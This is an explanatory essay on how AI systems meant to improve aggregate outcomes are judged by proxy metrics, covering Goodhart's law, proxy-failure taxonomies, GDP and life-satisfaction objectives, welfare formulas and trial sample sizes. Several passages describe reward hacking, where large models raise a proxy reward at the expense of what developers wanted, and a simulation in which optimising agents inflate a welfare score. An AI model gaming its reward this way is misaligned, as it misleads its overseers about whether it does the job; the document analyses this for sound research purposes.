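# Choosing success metrics for AI systems meant to serve aggregate outcomes

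## From a social goal to a number a system can optimise

A success metric is a number people use to judge whether a system does the job they built it for. Some AI systems are meant to improve an aggregate outcome, a result summed or averaged over a whole population, such as the health of a country, the safety of a city, or the well-being of everyone who uses a service. Nobody can measure such an outcome directly, so the builders choose a proxy, something they can measure, and train or judge the system on that instead.

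The choice of metric matters more when a system learns its behaviour from data or trials than when it follows hand-written rules. A programmer who writes rules usually has the real purpose in mind, but a learning process is guided only by the metric and keeps whatever raises it, including methods that would appal the people who set it up. When the proxy keeps improving while the aggregate outcome stalls or gets worse, anyone who watches only the proxy will think the system is succeeding.

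### From goal to behaviour

Suppose a city wants to reduce harm from crime. The aggregate outcome is the total injury, loss and fear that crime causes its residents, including victims who never go to the police. The city cannot observe that total, but it has the police's count of recorded crimes, which councillors and newspapers already treat as a summary of how safe the city is. A published statistic like this is a broad indicator.

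The city now buys a system that decides each week how many patrols to send to each district. Engineers have to translate "safety" into an objective, a number that training will raise or lower, such as the recorded crimes expected next week, estimated from ten years of police files. This objective is already narrower than the indicator, since it covers only the next week and the offences in the database. A training procedure then adjusts thousands of parameters in a rule for placing patrols, keeps the adjustments that improve the objective, and stops when the budget runs out. The city uses the resulting rule to assign its patrols.

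Something drops out at every step. A plain count gives a stolen bicycle the same weight as a stabbing. Police files show where officers looked and who chose to call them. Even the last step, from objective to behaviour, is loose. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attack the common belief that training yields a model which actually satisfies its objective. They compare the trained model with the best conceivable one for the same objective, scoring both on the real conditions the model will meet, and split the shortfall into three parts, none of which can be negative:

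- approximation error, because the family of models under search may not contain the best one;
- estimation error, because the training data are a finite and often skewed sample of the world;
- optimisation error, because the search stops before it finds the best fit.

The deployed system can also change its own data. Officers record crime where they patrol, so the rule that assigns patrols this year affects next year's crime records.

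More data, bigger models and longer training shrink those three errors. They don't fix an objective that omits unreported assaults, and they may make the results worse, because a better-trained system optimises the wrong number more effectively. A city disappointed with its patrols therefore needs to know whether the system is failing to lower recorded crime or is lowering it without achieving what the city wanted.

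### Training, deciding and reporting

The city can use recorded crime in three ways, which differ in how much optimisation pressure they put on the number, meaning how hard and how widely some process searches for ways to improve it.

Training uses the metric at every step, perhaps millions of times, to search an enormous range of possible rules. A deployment decision optimises the metric much less strongly because it compares only two rules. The city runs the new rule in some districts and the old rule in others for three months, then adopts whichever had fewer recorded crimes. The mayor's publication of the annual figure involves no algorithmic search.

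El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a convenient way to measure optimisation pressure by the fraction of options left after keeping only those with the highest proxy scores. Picking the better of two rules keeps half the options, while picking the best of a million keeps a millionth. By this measure, a single launch decision applies far less pressure than a training run, but launch decisions add up. A company that runs five hundred comparisons a year and keeps the winner each time is slowly searching over versions of its product.

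Reporting a figure affects the behaviour of the people judged by it. A police chief whose contract depends on the annual crime figure has good reason to look for ways to lower it, including some that patrol-planning software doesn't have, such as recording fewer of the crimes that occur.

So a metric can be useful in one setting and misleading in another. In machine learning, *reward hacking* is when a system raises its proxy reward at the expense of what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how it begins in today's large models, whose proxy rewards come from human ratings, AI labels or automatic checks. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

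*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves results for both strong and weak optimisation pressure. Under strong pressure, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true objective. Under weak pressure, and given a fairly mild condition, some proxy does better than the status quo even if it carries very little information about that objective. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. The law establishes that a safe level of pressure exists, but not how the city can find it.

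### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem came out of British monetary policy. In 1970 economists at the Bank of England, including Charles Goodhart, estimated equations relating the money held by households and firms to income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. This became one of the arguments for scrapping direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Banks now had a reason to compete for deposits, so they offered much better rates on them. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank was not relying on, held up.

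Goodhart noticed that other countries had had the same experience between 1972 and 1974, and that the equation that failed most clearly was almost always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He stated this as a law in a half-joking footnote to a 1975 paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia. As quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites later supporting evidence from a comparison of developed economies, in which the money measure each country targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target.

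Goodhart's claim is about a correlation, and it holds even when no one cheats. The banks were trying to attract depositors and had no interest in making an equation fail.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion independently and, according to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell went beyond Goodhart by claiming that the activity suffers as well as the number. One of his cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors' fees depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to items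 on the final test. The scores stopped indicating what the children knew, and the children spent their lessons memorising answers. Campbell also counted crime rates among the indicators that are easily corrupted.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." Neither Goodhart nor Campbell wrote that sentence. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities, following an earlier formulation by Keith Hoskin, as McIntyre (2000) records. It is short and general, but it leaves out the central bank and the equation, and gives no indication of how the failure happens.

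Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to produce the intended outcome. In the regressional case, choosing the options with the best proxy scores also chooses those whose scores are inflated by chance error. In the extremal case, heavy selection leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship between proxy and outcome no longer holds. In the causal case, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the two. In the adversarial case, somebody else with different aims breaks it. Several of these mechanisms often operate at once.

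*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that the regressional case does not resemble anything the original law was about. The second objection seems right historically, since the Bank of England's equation failed because banks changed their behaviour, and chance errors had little to do with it. But any inexact proxy produces the regressional effect, so a list for practical use should include it.

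Three of the four mechanisms work without an opponent, so the pattern also appears where nothing could be "gaming" a metric. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects cases from government, science, markets, machine learning, ecology and the brain under the name *proxy failure*. Some plants and mammals, for example, select among their embryos by a chemical signal that correlates with quality, and selection then favours embryos that produce more of the signal. John and colleagues argue that selection or incentives based on an imperfect proxy always create pressure towards divergence, but that the proxy and the goal actually diverge only where nothing in the system holds that pressure in check, and often only partially. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly concludes from the machine-learning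 literature that the gap between proxy and goal widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent.

### Three results that people confuse

A little notation helps here. Write V for the aggregate outcome, U for the proxy and X for the error, so that

U = V + X.

For the city, let V be the harm from crime with a minus sign in front, so that higher is better, and let U be the same thing as estimated from recorded crimes, at some fixed amount of harm per crime. X is then everything that moves the record without moving the harm. Clerical mistakes are only a small part of it. Comparing one year with the next gives

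change in U = change in V + change in X.

A constant error does not affect this comparison. If police records understate harm by the same amount every year, they still show correctly whether harm is falling. Errors that change over time can distort the comparison, and optimisation pressure can easily cause such changes.

Suppose the new patrol system goes live and the record improves by 200 units of harm. The invented figures below all fit that report.

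| What happened to harm | Change in U | Change in V | Change in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fell, by less than the record suggests | +200 | +120 | +80 |
| It did not change | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| It rose | +200 | −50 | +250 |

People apply the term "Goodhart's law" to every row, but the city should respond differently to each. In the top row, it should keep the system but discount the claims in the press release. In the middle row, it is paying for a system that brings no benefit. In the bottom row, it should switch the system off.

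Strathern's sentence doesn't distinguish between the rows, because it is about the measure and not the outcome. Her own example was examinations. The more everyone expects a good result, the less the result distinguishes one student from another. This makes results less useful to an employer reading CVs, but the students may still have learnt more.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show this mathematically in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, for a case in which outcome and error both follow bell curves and the outcome varies more than the error. As selection on the proxy gets stricter, the correlation between proxy and outcome among the surviving options falls towards zero, so the proxy is no longer a good measure in exactly Strathern's sense. But the expected outcome keeps rising without limit, usually by less than the proxy does. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

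El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a textbook case of the middle row. They take an outcome that can only lie between 0 and 1 and assume the error has an exponential distribution, so larger errors become rarer at a constant rate. Stricter selection raises the expected outcome at first, but past a certain threshold the expected outcome stays the same however much higher the proxy goes. Over-optimising is then useless but harmless, which they call a *weak* Goodhart's law. They call the law *strong* when over-optimising does harm, which can happen when enormous errors, though rare, are common enough to dominate the top scores.

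John and colleagues retell a real case of harm from Hanoi in 1902. French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats and then, as the corpses piled up, for tails alone. Residents delivered thousands of tails, and the tail count would have suggested steady progress until the scheme ended. But rats without tails began to appear around the city, apparently left alive to breed, and some people began farming rats. When the officials cancelled the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

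Maier and colleagues take the most pessimistic view of how often to expect the bottom row. They argue that harm is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the error is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for anything better and nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The uncertainty about the turning point is real, but the claim that harm is the default is harder to accept as it stands. It depends on the shape of the error and on how the error varies with the outcome, which Majka and El-Mhamdi say researchers still need to study in real applications. Also, not every use of a metric involves strong optimisation. A council that picks the better of two patrol rules is far from the limit in which the theorems apply.

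The city cannot tell which row it is in from recorded crime alone, because the entry under "change in U" is the same in all three. It needs a separate measure of V, such as a survey that asks a sample of residents what crimes they experienced last year, including any they did not report to the police.

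## Why GDP, life satisfaction and other broad indicators make poor objectives

A city that no longer trusts its crime count might decide that the count was too narrow and train its AI system on a broader measure. Gross domestic product (GDP) covers the whole economy, and a survey question about life satisfaction lets people weigh everything they care about, including their fear of crime. The city might expect a broad enough objective to leave the system fewer ways to raise its score while making people worse off.

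Broad indicators make poor objectives for two reasons. First, every indicator leaves things out or gives them the wrong weight, so a system that maximises it will drift towards whatever it overcounts. Second, the figures come out late, are later revised and change for many reasons unrelated to the system being trained. Statisticians can improve what an indicator measures without making it easier to tell whether a particular system raised it.

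### What GDP counts

GDP is the value, roughly at market prices, of the final goods and services a country produces in a quarter or a year. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US estimates of national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from such estimates, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Official statisticians agree. During the latest revision of the international rules for national accounts, the UN Statistics Division recorded a proposal to state that GDP and similar measures "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being".

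Two neighbours who each look after their own children add nothing to GDP by doing so. If each pays the other $20,000 a year to swap, GDP rises by $40,000, but the children get no more care than before. GDP also counts the timber from a felled forest without subtracting the loss of the forest, gives almost no weight to a free online service however useful it is, and is the same whether income goes to everyone or a few.

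These rules are sensible for measuring production, and an economist reading the figures can allow for them. A system trained to raise GDP has no incentive to do so, and moving childcare, cooking and friendship into the market would be among the easier ways to improve its score.

*Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, credits GDP growth with paying for health systems and schools, and so indirectly with longer lives and lower infant mortality. But the link is loose. In North America, healthy life expectancy began to stagnate in the early 2010s and was falling before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP per head grew strongly. The report adds that AI could bring both faster productivity growth and mass unemployment, so judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic".

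### What a life-satisfaction score misses

Life satisfaction surveys ask people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10, and the indicator is the average rating. Respondents decide for themselves how much each part of life matters, so nobody else has to put a dollar value on things like friendship. This makes life satisfaction seem like the natural replacement for GDP.

People's answers to life-satisfaction questions don't seem to weigh things the way their choices do. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, draws on an earlier experiment in which respondents said which hypothetical option they would choose and which would leave them more satisfied or happier. People were more likely to choose the option with the higher income than to expect it to raise their satisfaction. GDP gives too much weight to income and the things it buys, but a life-satisfaction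 question gives them too little if people's choices reflect what they care about.

A defender of life satisfaction can reply that the choices are mistaken. People may chase salaries that do little for them, and then the survey answer is the better guide to their welfare. The dispute is partly about what welfare is, so more data alone won't settle it. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues say, though, that the gaps look systematic and persist where other explanations are less plausible, and they treat the matter as open.

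Their point about targets holds even if the misweighting is small. Suppose people care equally about income and companionship, while their satisfaction scores weight companionship three times as heavily. A policy that lowers the income score by 3 and raises companionship by 2 changes welfare by

½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −0.5,

but changes the satisfaction score by

¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 2 = +0.75.

When nobody is trying to maximise life satisfaction, few policies have exactly this shape, and the score may be a decent guide. But a government that sets out to maximise the score on a limited budget will look for such policies, even with the best intentions, because they give the most satisfaction for the money. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues suggest it might underspend on education if people's ratings underweight the future, on foreign aid if they underweight strangers abroad, and on basic income support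 if they underweight what money buys. They still want governments to collect life-satisfaction data routinely, and see promise in combining several such questions into one index.

### How an index turns a value judgement into a weight

Combining several measures into one index means choosing weights. Suppose an index has two items, health and income, each already converted to a common scale. Policy A raises health by 6 points and income by 1, while Policy B raises health by 2 and income by 4. Policy A scores higher if the items are weighted equally, but Policy B scores higher if income counts twice as much as health.

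| Weight on health | Weight on income | Policy A | Policy B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | B |

Each policy has the same effects in both rows, but moving a tenth of the weight from health to income reverses the ranking. The ranking changes when the weight on health crosses three-sevenths, or about 0.43. No measurement of health or income can show whether the weight should be above or below that point, because that depends on how much of one people should give up for the other.

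According to the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, methods for setting weights differ mainly in who judges how much each component matters and how visibly they do so. Statistical methods derive weights from patterns in the data, which hides the judgement without removing it. Equal weights, which the UN's Human Development Index uses, are transparent but essentially arbitrary. Panels of experts or citizens make the judgement openly, but the result depends on who sits on the panel and how the organisers frame the question. A fourth approach estimates weights from people's choices or from their answers to life-satisfaction questions, but there is dispute over which of these to trust.

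Arbitrary weights matter more in an objective than in a published ranking, where adjusting one might only move a country from ninth to eleventh. If a learned system has a fixed budget, maximises a plain weighted sum, and gets as much from each extra dollar as from the last, its best plan is to spend everything on whichever item yields the most index points per dollar. When health and income yield nearly the same, a tiny change in the weights can move the entire budget from one to the other. Real programmes have diminishing returns, which make the shift more gradual, but only if the index reflects them. The Club of Rome makes a similar complaint in *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition*, saying that well-being doesn't behave linearly, so simple weighted averages can distort country rankings and mask structural weaknesses.

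### The UN's dashboard

The United Nations ran into the problem of weights in its own search for something to set beside GDP. Member states asked for a limited number of indicators in the 2024 Pact for the Future, and the Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025. A year later the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed 31 indicators, close to half of them from the existing Sustainable Development Goals. They fall under four headings:

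- foundational principles, such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions;
- current well-being, including healthy life expectancy, homicides, life satisfaction and loneliness;
- equity and inclusion, such as the share of people below a poverty line and the wealth of the richest 1%;
- sustainability and resilience, which covers the stocks of natural, human and other capital that future well-being depends on.

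A dashboard shows which parts of life are getting better and which are getting worse, so a government can act on specific problems. It can't show whether a country is better off overall when health improves and safety declines. GDP owes much of its influence to being a single headline number. The group's members saw the appeal of such a number and sketched two. One adjusts household income up or down according to inequality. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the result when health, environmental quality or some other part of life falls short of a benchmark. After long deliberation, the members could not agree on either, and recommended further work on a small number of headline figures to publish alongside GDP.

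Governments have not agreed on headline numbers either. The United Nations (2026) gathered more than 160 submissions over the summer and reported in September that some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few and some wanted one composite index. Talks aimed at a General Assembly resolution resumed in November. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed published reactions to the proposal and found the same split. Some commentators thought policymakers would fall back on GDP without an equally simple alternative, while others thought a single figure would defeat the purpose.

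Standard training needs a single number to raise, so an engineer who wants to train an AI system on the dashboard must first choose the 31 weights that the experts declined to choose. If the system already has a narrower objective, the engineer can instead use the dashboard as a set of checks. This requires no weights, but the engineer must decide how far each indicator may fall.

### Welfare formulas for AI

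Several researchers have gone ahead and written the single number down. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published in 2020. In a small simulated world, learning agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for coins. A second learning system, the planner, set their income tax rates. Its objective was

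equality × productivity = (1 − G × N/(N − 1)) × total coins,

where N is the number of agents and G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Zheng and colleagues argued that standard tax theory relies on strong simplifying assumptions about how people respond to taxes, while a simulation can learn the taxes and the responses together. Their AI planner scored 16% higher on the product of equality and productivity than economist Emmanuel Saez's tax formula. The agents also learnt to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes.

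The formula "equality times productivity" contains a stronger value judgement than its name suggests. It equals the number of agents times the average holding of the poorer member of a randomly chosen pair. With three agents holding 10, 20 and 60 coins, the poorer members of the three possible pairs hold 10, 10 and 20. The average is 13⅓, so the score is 40. If the richest agent had 600 coins instead of 60, the score would still be 40. Some people will think that right and others absurd, but few would guess it from the name. The formula also counts only coins. The agents disliked working, but this objective left out their effort, although the researchers tested another that included it.

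Salesforce researchers later adapted the method to pandemic restrictions, with a planner that maximised a weighted sum of a health index and an economic index. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind avoided writing a welfare formula. They trained a system to share out the proceeds of an investment game by rewarding it for winning the votes of human players. Voting lets the people affected judge the outcome, but it excludes anyone affected who has no vote.

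In 2026 two proposals went well beyond coins. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, start from the claim that AI magnifies whatever objective people give it, so narrow objectives such as engagement and profit will do more damage as systems improve. They define flourishing, F, as a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, with weights that add up to 1. An AI system's reward would then be

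R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit, output or some other conventional goal. They also propose a Return on Flourishing, the change in F divided by the resources spent.

Both formulas permit trades that Ruan and colleagues want to forbid. In the reward, enough extra profit can offset any loss of flourishing, and the amount needed depends on α and β, which nobody has estimated. Within F, gains in wealth can offset increases in loneliness. The return, like any ratio, also ignores scale, so a $1,000 scheme that adds 2 units of flourishing scores twice as well as a $1 million scheme that adds 1,000 units.

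Ruan and colleagues recognize that a sum lets gains in one dimension offset losses in another, so they put their safeguards outside the formula. A company should normally expand an AI system only if the overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise, no dimension falls below an agreed threshold, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds when the weights change, and no feasible alternative does better. In their invented example, a company's new system raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. Under these rules the company must redesign the system. The thresholds mostly determine that verdict, and they would do so equally well without an overall total. The framework has not been tested in the field, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not ready to serve as a reward function.

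Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, is bolder. He argues that an AI system can pass every test in current AI regulation while the combined effect of many such systems wrecks wages and the tax base, and that regulators need a number to detect this. His formula multiplies three terms:

HUF = A × W × E.

A, for agency, falls when freed hours are wasted, fewer people have jobs, or wages drop below a living wage. W, for well-being, rises as people get more time for family and rest. E, for economic stability, combines output per head with income equality and employment. Kandasamy multiplies the terms so that a zero in any one makes the whole score zero and the others cannot hide a collapse.

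As long as no term is zero, though, a gain in one can offset a loss in another, and the assumptions make one term much easier to raise than the rest. A worker starts with 7 hours a week for family and 8 for rest, outside a protected weekend. If automation frees 30 hours and a little over half of them go to family and rest, both amounts roughly double and so does W. E can hardly change, because the model assumes that automating the entire working week would raise output per head by at most 6.6%. Kandasamy attributes that ceiling to the economist Daron Acemoglu, but elsewhere in the paper he quotes an Acemoglu estimate a tenth as large, 0.66% over a decade. Either figure describes the AI of a few years ago. The formula also omits health and safety and, as he acknowledges, tools that make workers more capable without replacing them.

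He tested the formula in a simulated economy with agents representing government, industry and population. One set of agents followed the optimum he had derived by hand, and the other learned with HUF as its reward. In the version modelled on the United States, the learning agents pushed automation to 30 or 40 hours a week. W rose from 1.0 to between 2.0 and 2.4, A fell from about 0.95 to around 0.7, and wages dropped below the living-wage floor. The learning agents reached a HUF of 1.4 to 1.7, well above the 1.05 to 1.15 reached by the hand-derived strategy.

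The optimiser got a higher welfare score by giving people free time they couldn't afford to enjoy. This shows nothing about any real economy, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the formula as an objective. Kandasamy reports the result openly and concludes that regulators should enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately from the score. His case for where that minimum lies is weaker. He argues that it doesn't depend on how much people value free time, because W equals 1 before any automation. But the effect of a first hour of automation depends on how fast W rises from 1, which depends on how much people value that time.

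A companion index in the same paper shows how a seemingly minor step can decide a result. The index multiplies GDP per head by one minus the Gini coefficient and divides by consumer prices. Kandasamy finds it below GDP per head in every G7 economy from 2010 to 2026. But the GDP figures are already adjusted for inflation. Dividing by prices again lowers the index by about 31% over fifteen years of 2.5% inflation, even if inequality never changes. He defends the second adjustment as deliberate, since consumer prices and the GDP deflator cover different goods, but it accounts for much of the gap he reports.

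### Late, revised and hard to attribute

Suppose someone did find the perfect index. A learning system would still need to find out whether its actions had raised it.

GDP is published four times a year, so a decade provides only forty readings, while the patrol system in the earlier example had thousands of parameters to adjust. Other indicators are slower. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP puts the average delay for several of its indicators at two to four years, and a company may replace its AI system several times in that period. Companies have a milder version of this problem with their north star metrics, the slow but important measures they most want to raise, such as long-term retention.

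GDP figures also change after publication. In May 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026*, lowered its estimate of annualised US growth for that quarter from 2.0% to 1.6%. Its third estimate raised the figure to 2.1%. A system that adjusted itself after each announcement would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two revisions. An economist at the Richmond Fed (2026), a regional arm of the US central bank, cites a larger revision, from 3.0% to 3.8%, for growth in the second quarter of 2025.

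The bureau's *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (2026) finds that revisions are generally small and don't substantively change the picture of the economy. That is good enough for deciding whether the country is in recession, but to credit an AI system, revisions have to be small compared with that system's effect. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66% over a decade is under 0.07% a year for all AI together. The estimate is cautious and already old, but even a figure several times larger would be smaller than the revision between May and the third estimate, and any one system accounts for only part of AI's total effect.

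Attributing a change to the system is harder than getting a final, accurate figure, because nobody can observe the same country without the system. If life satisfaction rises after a national launch, the cause might be the system, cheaper energy, a mild winter or a popular new government. Ten other AI systems may also have launched in the same quarter. Comparing life satisfaction before and after the launch can't separate these possible causes.

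The usual answer is a comparison group. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a company introduce a system unit by unit over twelve months, so that the late adopters show what would have happened without it. Even researchers use comparison groups less often than they should. Ruan and colleagues note that many studies of chatbots and well-being compare one kind of chatbot with another, such as text with voice, and don't include a group that uses no chatbot. Those studies can show which design is better for people, but not whether either one benefits them.

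Random assignment can also mislead when the treatment affects people outside the treated group. Patrols that drive burglars out of one district may send them to an untreated one, which raises burglary there and makes the system look more effective than it is. An AI tool may help its users win jobs that non-users would otherwise have gotten. A trial would then record a large benefit even if total employment hadn't changed.

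Leave all that aside and suppose that the effects don't spread and the assignment is perfectly random. The number of people needed is still enormous. A standard formula gives the size of each group:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

Here σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary, and δ is the smallest average effect the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. On a ten-point life-satisfaction scale, σ is about 2. For an effect of 0.01, the calculation is

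n = 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 0.0001 = 627,200,

or about 627,000 people in each group and 1.25 million in all.

| Average effect on life satisfaction | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,272 |
| 0.05 | 25,088 |
| 0.01 | 627,200 |
| 0.005 | 2,508,800 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample. A survey with a thousand people in each group can reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a point or more, which is a large effect to expect from a recommendation system or a patrol schedule.

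A small average effect on life satisfaction can be large in total. If one person in a hundred moves up by one point and nobody else changes, the average rises by only 0.01, but across a country of 50 million people that adds up to 500,000 points for every year it lasts. A fall of the same size would be a serious harm, and an ordinary trial would miss it just as easily.

If researchers survey the same people before and after, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.6, the required number of respondents falls by 36% to about 401,000 per group. Assigning whole districts instead of individuals raises the number, because neighbours share schools, weather and local news, so their answers provide less information than those of the same number of strangers. With 200 respondents in each district, a correlation of just 0.02 between neighbours' answers multiplies the original requirement by 1 +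 199 × 0.02, or almost five, to more than three million per group.

Large platforms have enough users to run this experiment, but it would settle only one question about one version of a product. Training that made thousands of such comparisons would run out of people to survey, so developers use faster proxies and accept the risk that these will diverge from the intended outcome.

### When AI changes what the indicator means

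The discussion so far assumes that a broad indicator will keep its current relationship to welfare. GDP tracks living standards as well as it does partly because most households live on wages, and wages have been a large share of output. If that share fell, GDP could keep rising while living standards did not.

Suppose output per head is 100, with 60 of it paid in wages. Advanced AI then raises output by half, to 150, but does so much of the work that wages fall to 30% of the total, or 45. A planning system trained on GDP would score well, even though pay had fallen by a quarter.

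*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a general argument of this kind. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Because people can refuse to work, buy or fight, institutions have a reason to treat them reasonably well. If AI can take over those roles, that reason weakens, even if no AI system rebels and every step looks sensible to whoever takes it. The losses may also reinforce one another, since people who lose economic power have less influence over the laws that could restore it.

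Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies similar reasoning to measurement. She expects output to become less closely tied to human labour and to flourishing, and prices to become less closely tied to social value. She also describes a problem for surveys and market data. A system that advises and persuades people can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, so evidence that people are getting what they want would be a weaker sign that they are doing well.

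One objection is that wages are not the only way people share in output. Pensioners already live without them, and governments can tax and redistribute. Kandasamy points to Denmark and Sweden, which combine some of the world's highest densities of industrial robots with the lowest inequality in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They spend 2.05% and 1.27% of GDP on programmes that help people into work, against 0.10% in the United States. This shows that automation need not break the link between GDP and living standards. It is weaker evidence about an economy that hardly needs workers, because Danish and Swedish workers have strong unions and their employers still need them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that political support for redistribution might decline along with wages.

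Another objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. If everyone has a capable and loyal assistant, voters and small investors should be better at protecting their interests than they are now. That would help with problems caused by ignorance or lack of time, but less where each firm or country automates because its rivals do, since good advice to each might be to automate faster.

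The evidence on employment doesn't yet show the break. Ruan surveys studies with mixed results. They found job growth in AI-exposed work in Europe before generative AI, job losses linked to AI adoption across US commuting zones, and small effects on pay and hours in the first years of chatbots. Kandasamy reports that US layoffs which employers blamed on AI rose from 4,247 in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025, but he accepts that they remain a fraction of all job losses. An employer's stated reason also doesn't prove the cause. Most of this research concerns systems much weaker than today's. Doubting that wages will collapse is reasonable, but it doesn't justify training a powerful system on the assumption that they can't.

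The argument is also much stronger against GDP than against some other indicators. In the invented economy above, median household income would have fallen as wages fell, unless transfers made up the difference. Average household income might not have fallen, because a few very rich owners can keep an average high. The UN's dashboard would show part of the change in its measures of inequality, poverty and unused labour, though perhaps two to four years late.

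## How picking the highest scores can pick measurement errors

A developer who can't wait years for a national statistic has to compare options by a quicker score, and every such score contains error. Suppose a health ministry scores 10,000 possible programmes on small pilots and funds the ten with the highest scores. Even if nobody manipulates the pilots and better programmes tend to score higher, the ten winners will on average perform worse than their scores indicated, because their high scores are partly due to error. The size of this shortfall depends mostly on how common very large errors are.

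### Regression to the mean

As before, V is a programme's true effect, X is the error and U = V + X is the score. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. E[V | U = u] is the average true effect of programmes that score exactly u.

V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so their averages given the score must be equal. They must also add up to the score:

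E[V | U = u] + E[X | U = u] = u, so E[V | U = u] = u/2.

On average, programmes that score 4 have a true effect of 2 and a measurement error of 2. If the ministry piloted each one again, with fresh errors, their average score would drop to 2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general version. When V and X both average zero,

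E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, or squared standard deviation. The formula is exact if both are normal. If the errors vary a quarter as much as the true effects, 80% of a high score is real.

When every score has the same error variance, regression toward the mean does not change the ranking. The ministry still funds the best programmes it could have identified, and its only error is a forecast that is too high. But pilots differ in size, and so in error variance. A programme that scores 4 in a tiny pilot with error variance 1 has an expected effect of 2, while one that scores 3 in a bigger pilot with error variance 0.25 has an expected effect of 2.4. Ranking by raw score puts the first programme ahead even though its expected effect is smaller.

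### Ten winners out of 10,000

Let the true effects of the 10,000 programmes follow a standard normal distribution, and compare three versions of the scores.

With no error, the ten winners are the top 0.1%, and their average true effect is about 3.4 standard deviations.

If the measurement error is normal and has the same spread as the true effects, scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the winners' average score is about 4.8. Their average true effect is half of that, about 2.4. This is some 30% less than the ministry would have gained with perfect measurement, but the winners are still excellent.

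In the last version, 99% of the scores are exact and 1% have an error spread evenly between 10 and 1,000, perhaps because a clerk entered results in the wrong units. The best exact score is about 4, so the 100 programmes with faulty scores fill the top 100 places. The ten winners have errors of roughly 900 to 1,000, and neighbouring errors are about 10 points apart, so a true effect of 1 or 2 rarely changes which programmes win. The winners' average true effect is about 0, the same as for ten programmes chosen at random.

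| Programmes funded | True effect, no error | True effect, normal error | True effect, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
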